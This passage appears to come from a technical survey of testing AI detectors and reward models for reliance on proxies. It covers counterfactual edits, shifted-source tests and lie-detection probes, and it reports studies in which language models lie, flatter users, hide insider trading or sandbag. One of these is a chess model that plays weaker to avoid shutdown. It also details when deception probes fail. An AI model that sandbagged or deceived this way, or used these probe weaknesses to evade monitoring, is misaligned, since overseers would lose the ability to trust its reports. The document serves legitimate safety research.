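| Training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A classifier that ignored the edits would give each revised review the same verdict as the original, so it would be right on about 21% of the revised reviews. The network trained on original reviews did better, so it responded to some of what the workers changed, but it was barely above chance. The network trained only on revised reviews (second row) did poorly on the originals, which shows that revised reviews have patterns of their own. The language model BERT did better on revised reviews, but on SNLI its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers had rewritten the first sentence of each pair.

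Kaushik and colleagues wanted better training data as well as a test, but the benefit for training is less certain. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) reported a negative result in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) focuses on testing models with *contrast sets*, which are groups of small variations on one test example, most of which change the correct label. In one example, a sentence correctly describes a photograph of two chow dogs facing each other. Changing "two" to "three" or "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the sentence false.

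The edits are small so that they change the label but keep any artefacts in the original. A classifier that relies on those artefacts will give the same verdict before and after the edit, so one verdict must be wrong. Gardner and colleagues measure this with *contrast consistency*, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. A constant detector fails every set that contains the original and at least one version with a different label. The measure is demanding, since a model that is right on each example with probability 0.9, independently, gets every example in a set of four right only 66% of the time.

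The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. Models scored up to 25% lower on these sets than on the original tests. They recommend that experts write the edits without checking how a model responds to them, because otherwise the test would concentrate on that model's weaknesses. About a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples.

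### Making a pair and checking it

Hand-made pairs are expensive. Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study took about five minutes to revise each review, and the whole study cost $10,778. Templates and word-swapping rules, such as replacing "he" with "she" throughout a text, are cheap and give exact control. They are less suitable for sensitivity tests because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, a program that could reliably change the correct label would usually need to be able to do the task already. Language models can make both kinds of edit in fluent prose, and one project used them to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

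Someone has to check that each edited example has the label the test assumes, whether a person or a model made the edit. Kaushik and colleagues had three new workers judge each revised sentence pair and discarded about 9% of the data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) audited 100 edits that one language model had made and a second model had approved, and found that 94 kept the correct label. At that rate, a perfect detector would appear to fail on about 6% of the pairs in an invariance test, because it would change its verdict when the label changed.

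Checking that nothing else changed is harder, partly because there is usually more than one way to make an edit. When two workers revised the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 26% on average. A developer can compare the length, spelling and vocabulary of the two versions, or train a classifier to tell edited texts from unedited ones. If the classifier succeeds on new pairs that should differ only in the tested feature, and can do so without using that feature, the edits also changed something else.

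A detector may also react to any edit at all. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.9% of them differently. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model answered 14.1% differently. The difference, about seven questions, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the 14.9% is not evidence of gender bias on its own.

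Their remedy is to use paraphrases as a placebo. For each edited text, a language model paraphrases the original, changing about the same share of the words as the edit did. The shares need to match because larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one question about whether a patient could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text and 14% when they altered 60%. The researchers then retested an earlier finding that gender and writing style affect language models' medical decisions. Only 5 of 120 comparisons with the placebo were significant, and none of those involved gender.

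This does not show that gender had no effect. The retest used only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would make the placebo too strong. But the method can detect large effects. When asked whether the patient was male, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases after the gender terms were swapped.

Changing a feature can shift a model's score without changing its verdict. In another experiment, Yang, Levy and colleagues asked the model Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. But it changed the verdict only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because most biographies scored too far from the threshold for a shift of 0.5 to cross it.

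### Traces left by rewriting

When language models rewrite a text to change one feature, they often change others too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, even when instructed to change nothing else. If a reward model gives lower scores to text with typos, a rewrite that corrects them will score higher than it should.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not matter, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with one. One misspelled review beginning with "It" scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" but also fixed the typing errors, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores suggests that the opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

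Their solution is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o changed its own version to begin with "It" again, the score was still −5.6. Both rewrites were free of errors, so the comparison between them correctly gave an effect of zero. Write Re(y, w) for the rewrite of an answer y that sets the feature to w, and R for the reward. The estimated effect is the average of

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for answers that have the feature

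R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for answers that lack it

In the example of the reward model that adds 0.8 for length, suppose rewriting also improves the prose, which adds 0.3 to any score.

| Comparison | Effect of length | Effect of rewriting | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long original minus its shortened rewrite | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lengthened rewrite minus its short original | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
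| Long rewrite minus short rewrite | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effects of everything else. The first assumption can fail for length. A model may add useful examples when it lengthens an answer but remove only repetition when it shortens one. The comparison would then count the value of the examples as an effect of length.

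Double rewriting worked well in two experiments where the researchers had good reason to expect an effect near zero. As they added more typing errors to reviews beginning with a vowel, the estimates from simple averages and single rewrites moved further below zero, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it. For several leading reward models, double rewriting gave a much smaller effect of length than simple averages did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measured it. That would not explain the results of Fein and colleagues, who compared padded and concise versions of the same solutions. However, their padded versions may also have differed in ways other than length.

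In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used rewrites on both sides to test a new way of training reward models. Their method trains a second network to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. The reward model's training then uses the quality of that reconstruction as a measure of whether the answer addresses the prompt.

A language model lengthened each answer, then shortened the lengthened version. It also wrote a separate long version that drifted slightly off topic. The lengthened and re-shortened versions should differ only in length, so comparing them is an invariance test. The two long versions should differ in relevance, so comparing them is a sensitivity test. The table gives the published accuracies for reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

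| Comparison | Ordinary training | New method | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthened and re-shortened | 24.6% | 48.0% | 50% |
| Lengthened and lengthened off topic | 50.0% | 64.2% | 100% |

The paper's discussion implies that choosing the shorter version counts as correct in the first row. If so, the ordinary reward model chose the longer version about three times in four, while the new one chose each version almost equally often. The ordinary model was also at chance on relevance, so it failed both tests. The paper describes 100 pairs of this type, which would give each figure a standard error of about five points. With that sample size, the difference is clear for length but less certain for relevance. The control is also imperfect because the re-shortened version has been through the language model twice and the others only once.

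Another test in the same paper lacks this control. The network that reconstructs prompts favoured the human-preferred answer over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases. Since every comparison was between an original and a rewrite, some of this success may have come from recognising the rewriter's style.

### Pairs for training and scoring reward models

Some researchers train reward models on both kinds of pair. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a language model first lists qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version, which teaches it to be sensitive to that quality.

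The researchers teach invariance by pairing two answers with an unrelated question and training the reward model to treat them as a tie. Suppose one explanation of photosynthesis is clearer than another but also longer. Both are useless as answers to a question about tax law, so the reward model should learn that length alone does not make an answer better. The method does not require anyone to list the proxies in advance, and it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%. It still depends on the language model's list of qualities and on rewrites that the researchers describe as approximations.

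*DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model depends on surface features. In each pair of answers, it rewrites the preferred answer to remove features such as formatting or wordiness, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. If m is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's, and m′ is the same difference after the rewrite, the method records the size of the change, |m − m′|, and counts a flip if m′ is below zero.

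The reward model that adds 0.8 for length shows why it is useful to measure both the change in score difference and the number of flips. Suppose the preferred answer is correct and long, and the rejected one is wrong. Shortening the preferred answer reduces the score difference by 0.8. If the rejected answer is short, the difference falls from 1.3 to 0.5 and the preference survives. If the rejected answer is long, the difference falls from 0.5 to −0.3 and the preference flips. The model depends on length equally in both cases, but a count of flips would detect this only in the second.

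*DynaCF* counts a pair as a flip even if the reward model already favoured the rejected answer before the edit. It also sets the sensitivity score to zero when no valid rewrite exists, so an untestable pair gets the same score as one on which the reward model is perfectly stable.

A third approach requires the reward to be independent of features such as length or flattery. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this condition. Its reward model separates its internal representation into a part that it uses for scoring and a part that should contain everything irrelevant. If independence is meant across a collection of answers, it is a different requirement from a zero invariance effect. When correct answers in the collection tend to be long, the scores of a reward model that responds only to correctness will correlate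 with length, even though changing an answer's length alone would not affect its score.

One of the paper's tests adds the same flattering opening to the preferred and the rejected answer. If flattery adds 0.4 to every score, the difference between the two scores does not change, and neither does pairwise accuracy. Finding the effect requires comparing each answer's score with and without the flattery.

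*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes making a language model fairer by training it so that its answers earn similar rewards when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. The paper warns that the reward model may itself respond to that detail. If it scored the same answer higher for a male user than for a female user, the language model could earn equal rewards while giving the two users unequal answers.

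### Features nobody has named

An invariance test covers only the features someone thought to change. The company with the full-stop detector could vary the length, politeness, spelling and topic of its requests without finding anything wrong. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for contrast sets, which can reveal a model's errors on inputs near the original but can't rule them out, because nobody can write and label every possible variation.

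Sensitivity tests partly avoid this limit. If an editor makes a harmful request harmless but leaves the full stop in place, the full-stop detector will flag both versions. This exposes the fault even if nobody suspected punctuation, but it doesn't show which feature the detector was using. A detector that responds to both harm and full stops could still pass.

*UNMASK* automates the search for features to test. Ravuru and Srivastava give a language model some training examples without their labels and ask it for surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests on one part of the data to select the patterns that correlate with a label, and repeats the tests on another part. For MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, this reduced 625 suggestions to ten.

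The next step tests whether a particular classifier uses each pattern. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The pattern's program checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the edits significantly lower the probability it assigns to the associated label, and by more than a set minimum.

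The method confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. The table shows four of these patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, and the last three columns show the effect of removing the pattern.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Drop in probability | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
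| Sentences share over half their words | Follows | 3.18 | 13.2 points | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 points | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| "There" or "is" (or similar) in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 points | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| "Always" or "every" (or similar) in the first, "never" or "no" (or similar) in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

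The pattern in the last row had the strongest association with a label, but the method did not confirm that either model used it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a classifier may not use a pattern even if it is strongly associated with a label in the data. The principle is right, but this pattern is a weak example. Removing it lowered the probability by almost as much as removing negation did, and it occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a significant result.

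RoBERTa's results are better evidence. For three patterns that BERT used, including the one in the third row, the effect on RoBERTa was below three points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both models learned from the same examples, so analyzing the data alone could not have revealed this difference.

When the researchers applied the method to film reviews, they found words such as "superb" and "terrible" that strongly predicted the label, but they confirmed none of those they could test. The edits had to keep the sentiment, so they would have replaced a positive or negative expression with another of the same kind. The classifier's score barely changed, as it should if the classifier responds to sentiment and not to particular words.

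On a collection of toxic comments, the method confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Six contained words for groups of people, such as racial or religious terms, a fault Dixon and colleagues had found years earlier. But the largest drop, about 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults help make a comment toxic, so removing them may have reduced the toxicity itself. The method also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the drop for one may include the effects of others.

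The search can find only patterns that a short program can express, so it would miss a detector's reliance on topic or on an author's general style, including the style differences between language models that misled the sandbagging detector.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first part of the method to RewardBench 2. In the safety category, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. In the category that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved length, formatting or other features that do not depend on particular words. The analysis did not include a reward model, although the paper describes the results as recovering known biases of reward models. It found proxies that a reward model could use to score well on the benchmark. Showing whether a particular reward model uses them would require testing edits on that model. Some of the patterns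 may not be proxies, because refusing a dangerous request may be what makes one answer better than another.

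## Distribution-shifted tests: data from another source

A developer can test for proxies by applying a detector to data from a source not used in its training. This doesn't require naming the proxies first. The new data may come from other authors, cover other situations, or use another way of getting a model to lie. If the detector still does well, it relies on something the two sources have in common, which may be the intended property or a proxy.

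### Leaving one source out

*Leave-one-source-out* testing is cross-validation that holds out a whole dataset at a time instead of a random group of examples. Fomin tested harmful-prompt probes this way, training each on 17 of 18 datasets and testing it on the one left out. Across four language models, AUROCs were 0.080 to 0.165 lower than under ordinary cross-validation. The drop in accuracy varied by dataset, from 1 to 25 percentage points.

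A *transfer matrix* gives more detail. The developer trains a separate detector on each dataset and tests each detector on every dataset. Each row is a training set and each column is a test set. The diagonal cells are ordinary held-out scores, and the other cells show how well each detector transfers.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, built such a matrix for probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Five of the six datasets came from the Liars' Bench collection, and the sixth contained statements made under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The mean AUROC was 0.983 on the diagonal and 0.732 in the other 30 cells, six of which were below 0.5. When the probes were trained on five datasets and tested on the sixth, the mean rose to 0.850. Without the dataset in which the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, it was 0.915, so most of the remaining loss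 came from that one kind of lie.

Leave-one-source-out testing is closer to practice, since a developer would normally train on all the available data, but the matrix better shows which sources resemble each other. Both methods treat the available datasets as a sample of future ones, though there are usually few of them and they are not very independent. For example, Liars' Bench, Apollo Research's deception data and EleutherAI's test collection all include an insider-trading scenario.

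### When the shift breaks the link

A shifted test can separate the intended property from a proxy only if the proxy's link to the label is weaker, absent or reversed in the new source. The table shows this for the company's two detectors. The full-stop detector's AUROC again follows from the formula for a yes-or-no feature.

| New requests | Harmful ones with a full stop | Harmless ones with a full stop | AUROC, full-stop detector | AUROC, purpose detector |
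|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, same contractors and chat logs | 98% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| New contractors who punctuate less carefully | 70% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Users write both kinds | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The company could add a hundred new topics without learning anything about the full stop, because the same people would still write each half of the data. In the middle row, the detector's AUROC is 0.75 because its proxy has partly carried over. The detector has learned nothing about harm, although the score could be mistaken for that of a detector that has partly learned to recognise it.

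*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) is a real example of a test that changes the topic but not the procedure. Nyoma trained probes on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about geography, science or history, with 12 facts for each subject. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But every false answer followed a prompt that invited the model to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that only recognised the game would also have scored 1.000 on every subject.

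As Nyoma acknowledges, a stricter test would change how the researcher gets the model to lie. Another of Nyoma's experiments made this change, using a representation of activations that can be compared across language models. Probes trained on one model family had a mean AUROC of 0.933 on two other families. When the format of the lies also changed, the mean was 0.821.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of simulated robot movements in which the better movement always handled the larger of two cubes. Within each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. For the shifted test, they swapped the colours to break this link between size and colour. Some reward models received measurements of each cube, including its size and colour, and others received images.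 The table shows how often models trained in the ordinary way scored the better movement higher.

| Task | Measurements, held-out | Measurements, colours swapped | Images, held-out | Images, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

A reward model that used only colour would score 0% after the swap. The reward model for pulling scored close to that when it was given images, although its held-out accuracy was perfect. The reward model for pushing hardly used colour when it was given measurements. Size and colour predicted the label equally well in training, so the difference probably comes from how easy each was to extract. The measurements give size as a number, while in an image red and blue are easier to tell apart than large and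 small.

Most developers cannot swap the proxy like this, but they can check whether a new source is suitable. They can train a baseline that receives only a suspected proxy, such as the opening words of the prompt, and test it on the new source. If the baseline transfers as well as the detector, testing on that source cannot show whether the detector uses the proxy or the intended property.

### Twelve ways to make a model lie

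Many earlier lie detectors learned from lies that researchers wrote, which may differ from the lies a language model produces itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues tested whether this mismatch explained the detectors' poor transfer in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They put models under pressure in 12 settings and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

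In one setting, a chess-playing model is told in its prompt that it will be shut down permanently if its rating rises above 1200, and it chooses a weaker move than it otherwise would. In another, the model picks a wrong multiple-choice option that is marked with a star, then justifies its answer without mentioning the star. Other settings lead models to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, deny an ability, or defend an employer.

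To find lies, the researchers asked models each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about each case and changed about 25% of the labels. Most of the changes involved agreement with users, because the original rule had counted any shift towards the user's view as a lie, but models sometimes change their answers at random.

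The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on both halves. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the trained types, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other types, barely better than the same models did with only a prompt. Neither further training nor mixing in more types of lie closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

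Detectors transferred better between settings that were similar on the surface. Training on one kind of agreement with users helped detect other kinds. Training on a setting in which models deny an ability involving ASCII text helped detect deliberately weak chess, where the model also appears less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lie hardly ever recognised sandbagging.

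In several of the published examples, the honest answer follows a plain question and the lie follows a question with added pressure. If the rest of the training data has the same pattern, a detector could do well in each training setting by using that setting's form of pressure as a proxy for lying. This would not help it in a setting where the pressure takes a different form.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three other explanations, each of which would also let a detector succeed by learning the surface form of a setting.

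- **No access to the cause.** The model that followed the star may have no information about why it chose that answer when it later explains itself. It would then be inventing a reason, not hiding one, and training could not teach it to report something it cannot access.
- **Reflexes.** Some agreement with users may be a reflex of the kind Smith and colleagues described.
- **Changed beliefs.** If a role changes what the model believes, as Smith and colleagues warned, the label is wrong and the detector learns to spot the change of context.

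Models detected lies better when the prompt asked about another AI's conversation than when it asked about their own. This fits the idea that the model lacks access to the cause, but a model playing a role may also avoid admitting a lie because that would break character. The other two explanations attribute the problem to the labels. GPT-5's review provides some evidence for them, since it changed 46% of the labels in the setting where users' messages were presented as the model's own earlier output.

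However, random labelling errors cannot explain much of the gap. If a share e of each label were wrong at random, even a perfect detector would score an AUROC of only 1 − e. The detector scored 0.95 on the trained types, so at most about 5% of each label there could be wrong at random. Any other errors must follow a pattern that the detector could learn, for example if all harmless answers of one kind were labelled "lie".

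A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training, so the conversations contained enough information to predict the labels across settings. Some of that information may be trivial, because the system prompt in one setting includes an explicit instruction to lie.

### Rankings that reverse

Transfer was much worse for probes on five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. For each model, a probe was trained on each of three Apollo Research datasets (role-play, insider trading and sandbagging) and tested on the other two. Each model's mean AUROC within a dataset was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across datasets, the mean over all 30 tests was 0.468.

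That average includes five tests, one per model, in which probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging answers the wrong way round, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. The other 25 tests averaged 0.52. Reversing the five probes' verdicts would have raised their AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse them.

The role-play data consists of free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that the label can be predicted from something simple about the answers. The failures could also arise because Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the answers and the smaller models only read them. A model with 1 billion parameters may not have learned the facts that make an answer false, in which case its activations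 would contain no sign of the lie for a probe to detect.

After the lie-detection competition, EleutherAI's researchers tested their remaining probes on models that wrote their own lies. The 28 test sets contained 6,168 examples, covering factual lies, secret-keeping, sandbagging, concealment by software agents and other behaviors. Every probe did very well on some sets and scored below chance on at least one. For all five linear probes they examined, at least one of these reversals was statistically significant.

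A probe at chance on all 28 test sets would have about a 50% probability of at least one significant reversal by luck at the usual 5% level. Reversals in five out of five probes are stronger evidence, though most of EleutherAI's probes were trained on the same competition data and may share its faults. The researchers interpret the reversals to mean that each probe had found a real sign of lying in some settings, but that its meaning changed in others. Their final entry used a single linear probe, and only for conversations that involved software tools and contained no factual claims that the judge could check.

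### A general signal that narrow training misses

These failures do not show that language models lack a general representation of lying, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, February 2026) shows. It reports tests of probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

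One of these contains *sycophantic lies*. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a short biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its own answer for the user's. Each lie had a matching honest reply to the same question and biography, except that the user preferred the model's original answer.

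In the other dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies. A probe would have an AUROC of 0 on these labels if it tracked literal truth and 1 if it tracked the user's expectations, but the probes' scores matched neither value.

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did well in every one, about as well as the best single-domain probe. A linear probe is one list of weights, so a single direction in the activations must separate the labels in all these domains. The single-domain probes missed this direction because their training data did not favor it over directions that work in only one domain, which is another case of underspecification.

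This result is limited because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain. Suppose one activation rises only when the model flatters a user, and another only when it states a false fact. A probe that adds the two detects both kinds of lie even if the model has no single representation of lying, and it may miss a third kind. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and they warn that a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception. Al Zami and colleagues tested this more directly by leaving out one source at a time. Joint training raised average performance, but the probe still missed one kind of lie.

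Adding variety also works better when it breaks a particular link. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained to separate truth from obedience scored at least 0.900 on both role-play tests for all three language models. By contrast, Al Zami and colleagues found that a detector trained on role-play responses to 150 varied questions had an average AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.911 for one trained on responses to the best single family of questions.

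### Measuring how similar two probes are

To explain which probes transferred, Ying and colleagues compared their weights. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 1 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was near 0 for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. The researchers therefore used a version called *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*:

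similarity = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. Removing Σ gives the ordinary cosine.

Suppose a model has only two activations. One probe adds them, so its weights are (1, 1). The other subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The ordinary cosine between these weight vectors is 0. But if the activations vary independently, with a variance of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, the new measure is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98. Both probes rank examples almost entirely by the first activation, because the second varies much less.

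Across pairs of datasets, the new measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the measure the correlation between those scores. A probe trained on the test domain is almost perfect there, so any probe whose scores closely follow its scores will also do well. The measure also cannot forecast transfer to an unlabelled source, because training the second probe requires labels from that source, and a developer who had those labels could measure the first probe's AUROC directly.

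Further training of the language model can change how well a probe transfers. Probes trained on the general kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the version trained for chat. So the result of a shifted test on one version of a model may not hold for another.

### Steering with general and specific directions

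Ying and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Llama model uses the directions that probes find. They added each direction to the model's internal computations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, then measured how much this changed the difference between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

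These effects are small: one raised the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and the other lowered them by about 7%. They may mean that the model computes its answers from specific directions, and that the general one is useful only to an outside observer. Another possible explanation is that the general direction combines factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions tested only facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Either way, the result doesn't count against using the general direction in a lie detector, since a detector can read information that the model never uses.

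### Selecting a few components

Even a probe trained on one source can sometimes transfer well if it uses fewer features. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They re-expressed the activations as *principal components* and kept the first 100. The first component is the direction in which the training activations vary most, the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on.

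Next, they searched for a small set of components that would transfer. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe's AUROC on the new source, and stopped when no addition helped. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, and they measured the final scores on examples left out of the search. The table gives the AUROCs for the two harder tests.

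| Probe | Concealing insider trading in a report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new source | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new source, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

On average, the search selected 15 components for the insider-trading reports and 14 for sandbagging, and it recovered most of the lost performance. The activations therefore contained the information, and the role-play data was enough to set the weights once the search had removed the misleading components. But the search needed labels from the new source, so its scores are an upper limit that a developer could not reach on a source without labels.

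To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars had the language model GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values of each component, describe the contrast, and rate how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. On insider trading, the 19 components with the top rating in two rounds closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search. On sandbagging, they closed 25%. One highly rated component contrasted denial with giving details, while a poorly rated one mostly separated talk of illness and leave from talk of projects.

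The search chose different sets of components for the three new sources, so the experiments do not show that one set works everywhere. (The third source was another insider-trading test, on which the full probe already reached 0.874.) Only five components appeared in more than one set, and none appeared in all three. One of those five was the poorly rated component about illness and leave, which suggests that a component can transfer between two datasets without having much to do with deception.

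### Why a transfer fails

A low score on a new source has at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

| Cause | AUROC on the new source | New probe trained on that source | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector relied on a proxy | Lower, sometimes below 0.5 | Usually succeeds | Change the proxy in counterfactual pairs |
| Scores moved relative to the threshold | Can stay high | Succeeds | Reset the threshold on negative examples from the new source |
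| The labels follow a different rule | Any value | May succeed | Relabel a sample from both sources by one rule |
| The input lacks the information | About 0.5 | Fails | Try other layers or a more flexible probe |

*Threshold drift* is the easiest to recognise. Al Zami and colleagues set a standard probe's threshold to flag 1% of a model's ordinary replies. In the dataset where the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies. Almost all the lies scored higher than that dataset's typical honest answer, but none reached the threshold. Resetting the threshold does not always help much. When the researchers set it to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies for any of four language models.

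A detector can also pass a shifted test for the wrong reason, and the same dataset provides an example. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flagged every denial, without reading any activations, would have an AUROC of 0.92. The researchers therefore compared lies and honest answers that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The probe's AUROC on these was 0.779, which is still above chance, but one random direction in 40 also scored above 0.733.

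*Changed labels* can make a good detector look bad, as in the dataset where true statements are labeled as lies. This may partly explain the poor transfer from factual lies to role-play in Hopkins and colleagues' study, since it is debatable whether a model playing a role is lying.

*Missing information* is harder to establish. If a new probe succeeds on the new source, the activations contain something that predicts the label there, but the probe may rely on another proxy. If it fails, it may have been too simple or read the wrong layer. Both problems make it harder to explain the fall in performance from prompted to trained lies that Cooney and colleagues reported.

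An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests that a proxy or the labels are responsible, since missing information would lower it only to about 0.5. An intermediate score such as 0.72 could result from any of the causes except threshold drift alone, and several may be contributing.

### Does accuracy on shifted data predict usefulness?

A developer can also check whether a reward model's performance on new data predicts the quality of the policies it trains. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on three simulated tasks, such as pushing a puck around a wall, and tested them on a fourth, in which the robot had to pick up the puck and place it on a target. They then used each reward model to train a policy for the fourth task. The correlation between the reward models' accuracy on that task and the policies' success rates was 0.92.

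Held-out accuracy on the three training tasks was a poor guide to how well the four reward models would do on a fourth task. Two of the models were trained conventionally, and two were trained with a new method to base each preference on a stated reason, such as "lifts puck cleanly". On the training tasks, the conventional models averaged 78% and 81% held-out accuracy, and the reason-based models both averaged 79%. On the fourth task, the conventional models scored about 55%, while the reason-based models scored 63% and 66% and produced more successful policies.

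A correlation from four reward models, each trained three times, is fragile, and much of it comes from the difference between the two pairs. The fourth task was new but did not reverse any known proxy, so the result supports testing on new tasks in general more than it supports the colour-swap test. The policies also learned from a fixed set of recorded movements, so they could not discover new movements that the reward model overrated, as a policy can when it generates its own behaviour during training.

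## Adversarial tests: searching for inputs where the detector fails

In an adversarial test, the tester searches for inputs that the detector gets wrong, using the detector's output to guide the search. This doesn't require anyone to name the proxy, as a counterfactual test usually does, or to find a source in which the proxy's link to the label has weakened, as a distribution-shifted test does.

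Suppose the full-stop detector flags a harmful request made up of 20 words and a full stop. A tester runs a program that deletes each word or punctuation mark in turn and checks whether the verdict changes. Within 21 attempts, the program deletes the full stop and the verdict changes. This shows the tester which edit mattered, even though they had no reason to suspect punctuation.

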